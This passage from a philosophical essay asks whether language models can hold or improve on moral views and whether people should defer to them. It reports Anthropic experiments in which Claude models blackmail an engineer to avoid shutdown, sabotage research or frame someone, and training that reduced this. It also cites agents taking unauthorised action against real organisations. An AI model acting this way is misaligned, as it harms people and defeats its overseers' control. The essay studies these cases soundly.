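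Vallor thinks the old patterns are not good enough, because climate change and the collapse of biodiversity call for ways of living together that nobody has tried. She asks who would climb an unfamiliar mountain while looking in a mirror that points backwards. She thinks people need practical wisdom instead, which she describes in a 2022 Carnegie Council podcast as the ability to act well without a map or a rulebook for the situation. It includes the ability to change one's values. She says in the podcast that Aristotle wanted to keep craftsmen from being citizens because they provided necessary services to others, and that Western ethics had little to say about care and service until feminist philosophers developed an ethics of care in the 1970s and 1980s. A model trained only on philosophy written before then would presumably have reproduced that neglect.

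### Repetition and commitment

The mirror metaphor combines two claims that need separate evidence. The repetition thesis is that models can only rearrange what people have already said and thought. The commitment thesis is that models produce moral language without holding the views it expresses. Vallor makes both claims in the Nautilus interview. She says that models "just recirculate the same patterns and shapes with slight statistical variations", and that a model asked how it reached a conclusion makes up reasoning it never followed and is not committed to.

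Either thesis could be true without the other. A man who holds exactly the same moral opinions as his grandmother, and acts on them even when it is to his disadvantage, is committed but not original. A program that shuffled moral words at random might produce a new principle, but it would not be committed to anything.

In *The AI Mirror*, Vallor explains commitment through the "space of reasons", a phrase from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Graeff (2025), in *The AI Mirror book review*, quotes her definition of being in this space as a mental position from which one can "hear, identify, offer, and evaluate reasons, typically with others". A judge in this position may hear the defence, change her mind about the sentence, and then have to treat the next similar defendant the same way. Vallor objects that machine learning can reach the answer without any of this reasoning.

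The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had drawn a similar line in a 2019 book. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a talk on the same theme, Smith calls what computers do "reckoning", or calculative rationality, and reserves "judgment" for deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Reckoning covers more than Weizenbaum's calculation, since it includes systems that learn from data without explicit rules. One of Smith's examples, quoted in Drossbucket's blog post *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), is a computer told to copy a file to a USB stick. If a trickster swaps the stick just beforehand, the computer copies the file to the wrong one and cannot understand that anything has gone wrong. It cannot tell a particular stick from the description "what is in the drive". A system with judgment would know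 that its descriptions must fit the world, and would care when they didn't. Smith still expects reckoning systems to change the world, so his distinction supports the commitment thesis but does not settle the repetition thesis.

### Could a machine have virtue?

Weizenbaum's prohibition applied however intelligent machines might become, while Vallor's denial concerns existing machines. She told Nautilus that she is "not opposed in principle" to building machine minds but doesn't think anyone is doing it now.

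Vallor goes further in *Moral machines*, written with the ethicist Wendell Wallach (Wallach and Vallor 2020). They criticise value alignment, the project of giving AI systems goals that match human values. They argue that its usual concepts, such as utility functions and agent preferences, have no ethical significance in themselves, and that a system could satisfy them without having anything like a good character. They conclude that we can be assured of the safety of human-level or superintelligent AI only if it embodies something like virtue, and they propose this as a better long-term goal for safety research. Recommending this goal to engineers suggests that they think it is possible in principle, though it does not show that anyone can achieve it.

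Vallor's earlier conference abstract, *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, is more cautious. She says that practical wisdom (*phronēsis* in Greek) brings together moral perception, fitting emotion and imagination, among other things, and that artificial agents have none of it. She considers an artificial version unrealizable for the foreseeable future, but still useful as an ideal against which to criticise cruder designs. She says few people meet this very high standard, and she does not rule out that machines eventually could.

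### Story's and Hudson's objections

Story accepts the mirror metaphor but thinks Vallor should have done more with it. He argues that people have always used devices such as rituals and memoirs to look at themselves, and that each kind shows something different. A memoir, for example, records thoughts and feelings that a chronicle of events leaves out. AI may have its own value as such a device, and he wishes she had explored it. This objection does not count against either thesis, since a mirror can be useful without judging anything.

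Story also doubts that people will go on mistaking language models for minds. Arthur Conan Doyle believed the Cottingley photographs, which seemed to show fairies, but people have since learned what a photograph can and cannot prove. Story expects a similar adjustment to language models. But language models reply to people, unlike photographs, and knowing how they work may not be enough to prevent the mistake. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and still wanted to be alone when she talked to it.

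Hudson attacks the commitment thesis. Vallor treats the opacity of these systems as a barrier to reasoning with them, because a model has no conception of its own program that it could discuss with us. Hudson replies that we might build AI that can communicate with us in the space of reasons. He offers ELIZA as a precedent because it gave people the experience of being heard and understood, and he asks what more the space of reasons could require. On Sellars's account, it requires speakers to be able to justify what they say. ELIZA produced that experience by swapping pronouns and could not have defended anything it said.

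Hudson does better with Sellars's own requirement, "justifying and being able to justify what one says", which sounds to him like something language models can do. Vallor had given a kind of answer before his review appeared, in the Nautilus interview, where she says that a model's account of its reasoning collapses into nonsense very quickly under questioning. She was describing the chatbots of 2024, and the claim no longer holds up well. Her other point, that the model produces its reasons after the fact, holds up better, but people do this too. She reports that audience members regularly tell her so, and she thinks this reply shrinks human beings until they resemble machines.

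She is entitled to resist the general conclusion, but she still has to explain what the difference is. A better candidate than opacity is whether the reasons a speaker gives affect what the speaker goes on to do, which researchers can test in machines. Opacity alone cannot be the difference, because human judges cannot describe what their neurons were doing when they passed sentence.

### New mathematics and new ethics

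Everyone learns morality from the past, so the fact that models do too is not enough to establish the repetition thesis. Vallor writes that learning from experience is not the same as repeating it. The reviewer for the magazine Comment complains, with some justice, that she never says how to tell the two apart.

The thesis that machines trained on human work can produce only "slight statistical variations" on it has failed in mathematics, where one can tell such variations from new ideas fairly well. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture about distances that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine describes the result as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, though human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks. That summer the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, already tired of such news, listed results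 from ten more open problems that an OpenAI model had solved in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. In one, the model constructed non-sofic groups, which nobody had known to exist. In another, it showed that even approximate solutions to the Closest Vector Problem, a question about regular grids of points, are hard to find.

The implications for ethics are less clear. A mathematician can let a model try thousands of strange ideas because a proof checker, a program that verifies each step, will reject the ones that don't work. Ethics has no such program. In 1780, the claim that slavery should be abolished everywhere departed from what most governments accepted, but so would a claim that they should extend it. Both are unusual relative to the record of human judgments, and that record doesn't show which is the insight. Vallor once told a leader in AI development that justice has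 no mathematical solution because it involves conflicting values that nobody can put on a single scale. He replied, "I think that just means you're bad at math." The mathematical results would support his view only if he could first produce such a scale.

People can check some moral reasoning, however, by testing whether a principle contradicts another they hold or depends on a false belief about the world. Much moral reform has consisted in noticing that an accepted principle covers people whom everyone had left out. A machine that finds unexpected connections between branches of mathematics might also notice such omissions, and people could then assess its argument for themselves. The ethics of care is a harder case because it drew attention to work that the philosophical record had largely ignored. A model can use only what someone has recorded, while the people who did the caring could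 also draw on their own experience.

Most moral problems are not new in this historic sense. A daughter deciding whether her father can live alone needs someone to notice what matters in his case, not a moral revolution. Other families' experience may help her, since an old idea may still be new to her. Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, makes a related point against Vallor's comparison with Narcissus, who falls in love with his own reflection: a vanity mirror shows only the person in front of it, while a language model reflects a whole society and can show its users views far from their own.

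The remaining doubt from the repetition thesis is whether models can choose. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, thinks Vallor's most original claim is that models extrapolate while people imagine futures and bring them about. Models now seem able to do at least some of the imagining. But Vallor says that people break out of old patterns when they "assert new moral claims in the world". Asserting a claim means standing by it, so the question is again whether models can commit to one.

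### What models say and what they do

Anthropic's researchers have evidence on whether a model's moral language affects its conduct. They placed Claude models in invented situations where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then tried several ways of training the misconduct out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

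The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the larger set, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced the best results on a broader assessment of misconduct, whereas training on cases like the test had led to little improvement beyond the test.

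This counts against a strong form of the commitment thesis. If a model's moral talk were only superficial, we would have no reason to expect that practice in advising other people would change what the model did when it faced temptation itself. The quality of the advice also mattered. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

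Other results in the same work support Vallor. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, whereas a person's honesty should not depend on the name they are given. The researchers suspect that the model treated the situation as the opening of a drama and continued it as readers of science fiction would expect. If so, the blackmail was a reflection in Vallor's sense. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail, which supports this interpretation. The experiments also show that training on reasons changes a model's conduct overall, but not that the reasons it gives on a particular occasion are what moved it to act.

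Models also misbehave outside invented stories. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* on a routine cyber test in July 2026 describes AI agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Conduct like this would not by itself show that a model's moral statements are empty, since people also do things they condemn. But virtue ethicists are strict about such cases. In the Carnegie Council podcast, Vallor cites Aristotle's idea that we are what we repeatedly do, and says that "that's not who I am" is a poor excuse for a pattern of harmful behaviour. By that standard, what the agents did counts for more than anything they could say about it. A machine would likewise deserve credit for acting well, repeatedly, in situations unlike its training and under whatever name. The Anthropic experiments are a modest step in that direction, but they used older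 models and mostly fictional settings.

Vallor would probably not accept even a long record of good conduct as enough. Thinking without experience, she told Nautilus, "is like water without the hydrogen", and on that view a machine that feels nothing cannot be committed to anything, however well it behaves. This may be right, but it makes the commitment thesis a claim about consciousness, which tests of conduct cannot settle. It also leaves open whether a machine without experience might still give better moral answers than the people who consult it.

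## If a machine reasoned better about morality, should people still decide?

Suppose a machine reached correct moral conclusions more often than the people who would otherwise decide, even though it felt nothing and had no commitments of its own. Anyone who still wanted people to decide would need a reason other than the machine's mistakes. Philosophers have offered three: a machine has no life that could give its moral words weight, nobody has to answer for what it decides, and people who merely follow it do not understand why they act as they do.

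### A life behind the words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has argued throughout his career for the good of the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam doesn't know what to do. He installs an app that replicates the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

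Sparrow believes Adam has hardly thought at all, and compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest, and Charles, who takes an engineer's word about his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow, and if the advice is wrong, they can tell themselves they chose sensibly. Adam can't do the same if he comes to believe he should have kept his father alive, because his remorse will be about what he did, whatever the app told him.

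The explanation comes from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Any competent person could do Brian's sum for him, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Others may still advise, and Sparrow most values advice from someone who has faced a similar choice. He thinks the weight of advice depends on the adviser's life and character, so the same sentence can be profound from one person and banal when printed on a tea towel. To stand behind such words, an adviser must be capable of remorse and have a life that guilt could blight or forgiveness transform. Others must also be able to tell real remorse from pretence, which Sparrow thinks requires an expressive face and body. Machines lack all this, so he concludes that their moral advice can carry no more weight than a book's.

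Sparrow calls this weight moral authority, which is different from the right to settle a question for others. A widow who once faced Adam's choice may have a lot to tell him, but she has no right to decide for him. Conversely, a judge has the right to sentence a burglar even if she has never been in prison or had anything stolen.

The example shows that following good advice leaves Adam responsible for his choice, but it shows less about whether he should follow it. Sparrow's Adam is careless, and a more thoughtful man could ask the app for considerations he had missed and then weigh them. The three people who need organs also have an interest in what Adam does, and whatever he owes them does not depend on how deeply he thought about his decision.

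### Someone who has to answer

Weizenbaum complained in 1972 that nobody could explain the decisions of the Pentagon's computers. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue that focusing on explanation is a mistake. They start from the "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. A learning system may harm someone in a way nobody could have foreseen or prevented, so it seems unfair to blame any particular person but also wrong to blame no one. The usual diagnosis is that people lack knowledge and control of what the system does, but people often lack both over their own actions. A doctor who misses a disease may not know why she missed it, and she still has to answer to the patient.

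Vallor and Vierkant emphasize that doctor and patient are vulnerable to each other. The patient may lose her health, and the doctor her reputation, confidence or professional standing. Because the patient's pain affects the doctor, she may check her guesses with a colleague next time. People learn to use power responsibly by facing those it has hurt, and a machine that feels nothing cannot learn this way.

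Now suppose the patient uploads her test results to an automated system, which makes the same mistake and leaves her permanently disabled. A medical professional checks samples of the system's output but never meets patients. The engineers and data scientists are just as remote from her, and none of them knows whose job it is to answer for the mistake.

Their argument has three premises: power over others requires someone who answers for its use, only a vulnerable person can answer in the full sense, and automated systems tend to leave no such person in place. A person can answer for something without being to blame for it. If someone borrows a friend's car and a passing driver dents it, the borrower has done nothing wrong but still owes the friend an explanation and perhaps help with the police report. A doctor could likewise answer for a machine's error that she could not have prevented.

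This makes the argument more plausible, but it also means a person need not make each decision. In another version of the medical example, the medic who receives the machine's diagnosis also invented, built and deployed the system alone. Vallor and Vierkant say he is plainly the one who must answer for the diagnosis, although the machine made it and he may not know how. A hospital could meet their demand by letting a good machine diagnose patients and making a named doctor responsible for the results.

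An answerable doctor would need real power, however. Their example of someone without it is the airline desk agent, who faces an angry, stranded passenger but can only read out what the computer has decided. The doctor would at least have to be able to offer a remedy and get the system changed. Signing its output would not be enough, though she would not have to make every diagnosis herself.

Engineers might instead correct the machine directly, without anyone having to feel anything. Vallor and Vierkant accept that this could improve its behaviour. They reply that holding people responsible is meant to form moral agents, and that being able to address the person who harmed you also sustains trust and care. The value they describe does not depend on accuracy, so making the machine more accurate would not refute their argument.

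The same concern appears in writing about war. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Elke Schwarz traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. She takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects, as human beings rather than datapoints. A word's origin can't settle who should decide, but she makes a good point against treating legal compliance as the whole of ethics. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) adds that even a justified decision to harm leaves a "moral remainder", a burden he thinks the humans who decide must bear. This matters if the machine is usually right, because its correct decisions will also hurt people, and those people may want someone to answer to them too.

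### Grasping the reasons

Moral deference means accepting a moral conclusion because a trusted source says so, without grasping the reasons. Alison Hills gives the best-known argument against it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she claims that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer, even to moral experts. Her later survey, *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013), uses the example of eating meat. Someone may take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to take her word, without asking why, that eating them is wrong, even if she is right.

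Hills thinks a bare moral verdict leaves out moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. These abilities take practice, so a verdict alone cannot pass them on. They matter because acting well means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to has done the right thing, but on her account his action has no moral worth.

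The conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Hills calls understanding an ideal but allows that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe women who tell him that a man is sexist, even if he can't see why. Howell goes further in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, arguing that deferring might almost always be the right choice, even though it could have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring.

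A machine could also give its reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues, against Hills, that testimony can be a source of moral understanding, and a patient machine that answered every question might be a good source. Whether an explanation is enough depends on what understanding is. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If that objection is right, Adam could repeat the app's explanation perfectly and still not understand what it means to let his father die.

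Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, points out that forming a moral belief on someone's word is much less troubling than keeping it on that basis. Someone may believe for twenty years that arctic foxes travel long distances because a friend once said so, but it would be disappointing if he believed for just as long, and only on the friend's word, that hunting them to extinction is wrong. On this view, a nurse may follow the machine during an emergency and think the matter through afterwards, but someone who follows it in every case may never do that thinking.

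### The case for deferring

David Enoch's reply to such arguments, *A defense of moral deference* (2014), begins with the people a decision affects. His main premise, given in the abstract of his *Moral Deference*, is that other things being equal, people must minimise their risk of acting wrongly. On this view, if someone else is more likely to be right, deferring to them can be admirable and is sometimes a duty.

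The objection to Hills is that a person who refuses better guidance gains understanding while other people bear the risk. Similarly, a surgeon who wants to improve should not insist on operating when a better surgeon is available. Knutzen, who thinks there is a standing presumption against moral deference, agrees that refusing to defer can be "unjustified recklessness".

Enoch still has to explain why deference seems "fishy," and he points to the emotions that go with moral judgment. A good person is usually moved by the patient's pain or the broken promise itself. Someone who defers may be moved only by the thought of doing whatever happens to be right. That is a shortcoming, but it would not justify exposing the patient to a greater risk.

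The reply is most effective against the understanding argument and less effective against the other two. Enoch can agree with Sparrow that Adam stays responsible, and add that responsible people use the best guidance they can get. He can also accept that someone must answer for the result, since a person can give the reason "I followed the machine because it wrongs fewer people" and a victim can dispute it.

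A duty to follow the machine does not give it moral authority either. A neighbour may know better than a child's parents how to raise the child, and the parents may be foolish to ignore her, but that does not entitle her to take over. Similarly, a court might have a duty to follow a machine that reasons better than it does, while keeping the power to stop following it.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose for illustration that officials make 1,000 decisions, each about one person, and 100 of the decisions are unjust. If a machine made the decisions, 40 would be unjust. A human reviewer who caught half of those would leave 20. But if the reviewer had lost skill after years of relying on the machine and caught only a tenth, 36 would remain.

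| Who decides | Individuals wronged | Wrongly overruled answers that would cancel the benefit of review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | – |
| Machine alone | 40 | – |
| Machine, with a reviewer who catches half its errors | 20 | 20 of 960 |
| Machine, with a reviewer who catches a tenth | 36 | 4 of 960 |

Enoch's side can point to the first two rows, where keeping the decisions with unaided people wrongs 60 more individuals. It would be hard to justify this to those 60 by saying that the officials had gained in understanding. The critics can point out that the best result needs a skilled person, and that deskilling wrongs 16 more. Anyone who wants to minimise wrongdoing therefore has a reason to protect human moral skill, even if they don't value it for its own sake.

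The figures of 20 and 36 leave out any of the machine's 960 correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules, and a real reviewer would overrule some. If the skilled reviewer wrongly overrules more than 20, about 2%, the review does more harm than good. For the deskilled reviewer the limit is four. An organisation whose reviewers have lost their skill might then do better without them, which is awkward for anyone who regards human review as a safeguard in itself.

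Keeping reviewers skilled also costs something. Suppose they stay good enough to catch half the machine's errors only if they decide a share *p* of the cases themselves, without the machine. The number of individuals wronged is then

100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 80*p*.

This is lower than 36 as long as *p* is less than one fifth. So up to 200 of the 1,000 cases could go to people for practice before the practice caused more wrongs than their skill prevented. But in every hundred such cases, people would wrong ten individuals instead of the two wronged by the machine with a skilled reviewer. Practising on old cases would avoid these extra wrongs, if it keeps people skilled. Vallor doubts that simulators can teach moral skill for war, and the studies of lost skill so far do not show how fast a moral reviewer would decline or how much practice would prevent it.

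The totals also don't show who suffers. A machine used in every office may repeat the same mistake against the same kind of person, whereas a hundred officials would make different ones. And the table does not show whether anyone faces the 20 who remain. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, traces the unease about moral deference to the way people govern morality together. This suggests that if a community works out its standards through its members' judgments, it loses something when most of them stop judging, even if each had a good reason to stop.

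### Knowing that the machine is better

The example's figures, 100 individuals wronged by people and 40 by the machine, are stipulated. In reality, someone would have to judge whether each decision was right. Suppose each has a plain yes or no answer, and a panel of people marks all 1,000 and gets 100 wrong. A perfect machine would then appear to make 100 errors, while a machine that copied the panel would appear perfect. The test measures agreement with the panel, so it counts the machine as wrong whenever the machine is right and the panel is mistaken.

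Hills acknowledges in her survey that moral experts have no accreditation and that disagreement in ethics is common, but she notes that these doubts apply equally to one's own judgment, so they don't justify trusting oneself. Sparrow's view that nobody can calculate reliability in moral matters therefore seems too strong. People can check whether a machine has its facts right and treats like cases alike. They can also check what it advised in cases where they later concluded that they had been wrong.

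None of these checks is enough alone. Someone can be consistent and cruel. Changing one's mind after hearing advice is weak evidence that the advice is good if the adviser is very persuasive, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments put more trust in the model that flattered them. A good record on cases where everyone agrees is weak evidence of good judgment on disputed ones, where people most want help.

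Enoch's duty applies only when someone has good reason to think the machine is better, and telling whether it is takes moral judgment. People who had handed over all their moral decisions would gradually become less able to tell whether they should continue. People therefore have a reason to keep enough skill to notice if the machine stops being better, though this does not justify refusing a better machine.

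### Advice without delegation

An artificial moral advisor seems to offer a compromise, since it gives moral advice but leaves the decision to a person. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed one in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), modelled on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike that judge, their advisor would take the user's own principles and values into account. They argue that it would strengthen people's autonomy by helping them act on what they already believe and make those beliefs more coherent.

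An advisor that works from the user's values suits a person whose principles are sound but who overlooks facts or applies those principles unevenly. It helps less when the principles themselves are wrong. The more it relies on the user's values, the less it can correct them, and the less wrongdoing Enoch could hope it would prevent. An advisor that pressed its own values would correct more, but users would have to trust it more, and that trust is hard to justify.

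Leaving the final choice to a person does not prevent delegation either, as Adam's use of his app shows. Whether an advisor helps people judge depends on how they use it, and perhaps on whether they are prompted for their own view before they see its advice.

People may be ready to defer to a machine's moral advice well before anyone has established that they should. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of The Ethicist, a column in The New York Times. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measured perceived quality, so it does not show that the advice was better.

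### Two positions of 2026

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. In it, the company says it wants Claude to be good and wise, and generally prefers cultivating the model's judgment to giving it strict rules. But during the present period of AI development, it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over its broader ethical judgment. Claude may disagree, object openly and refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction, even if it is confident that it is right. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training may give a model mistaken values without anyone, including the model, noticing. The company expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

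Under Anthropic's constitution, a model with excellent values should still accept human correction, because nobody can yet reliably distinguish it from a model that only seems to have such values. This reasoning does not assume that people judge better than Claude, and Anthropic accepts that they will sometimes overrule a machine that was right. Claude must accept the authority of the people overseeing it to correct it, but need not believe that their moral views are correct. Like Weizenbaum's conditional argument, however, this one supports human control only until people can verify what the machine is like.

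In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV writes that technology is neither inherently evil nor an enemy of humanity. But he denies that it can be neutral, because its character comes from the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. He calls on people to build for the common good and to share responsibility for doing so.

This reason for human responsibility would still hold even if a machine passed every test, because people would still have made it, paid for it and chosen to use it. That doesn't mean they must make each decision themselves, since people can be responsible for what they delegate. The encyclical also lists many responsible people. Sharing responsibility among all of them is fair, but the injured patient in Vallor and Vierkant's example would still need to know which of them to talk to.
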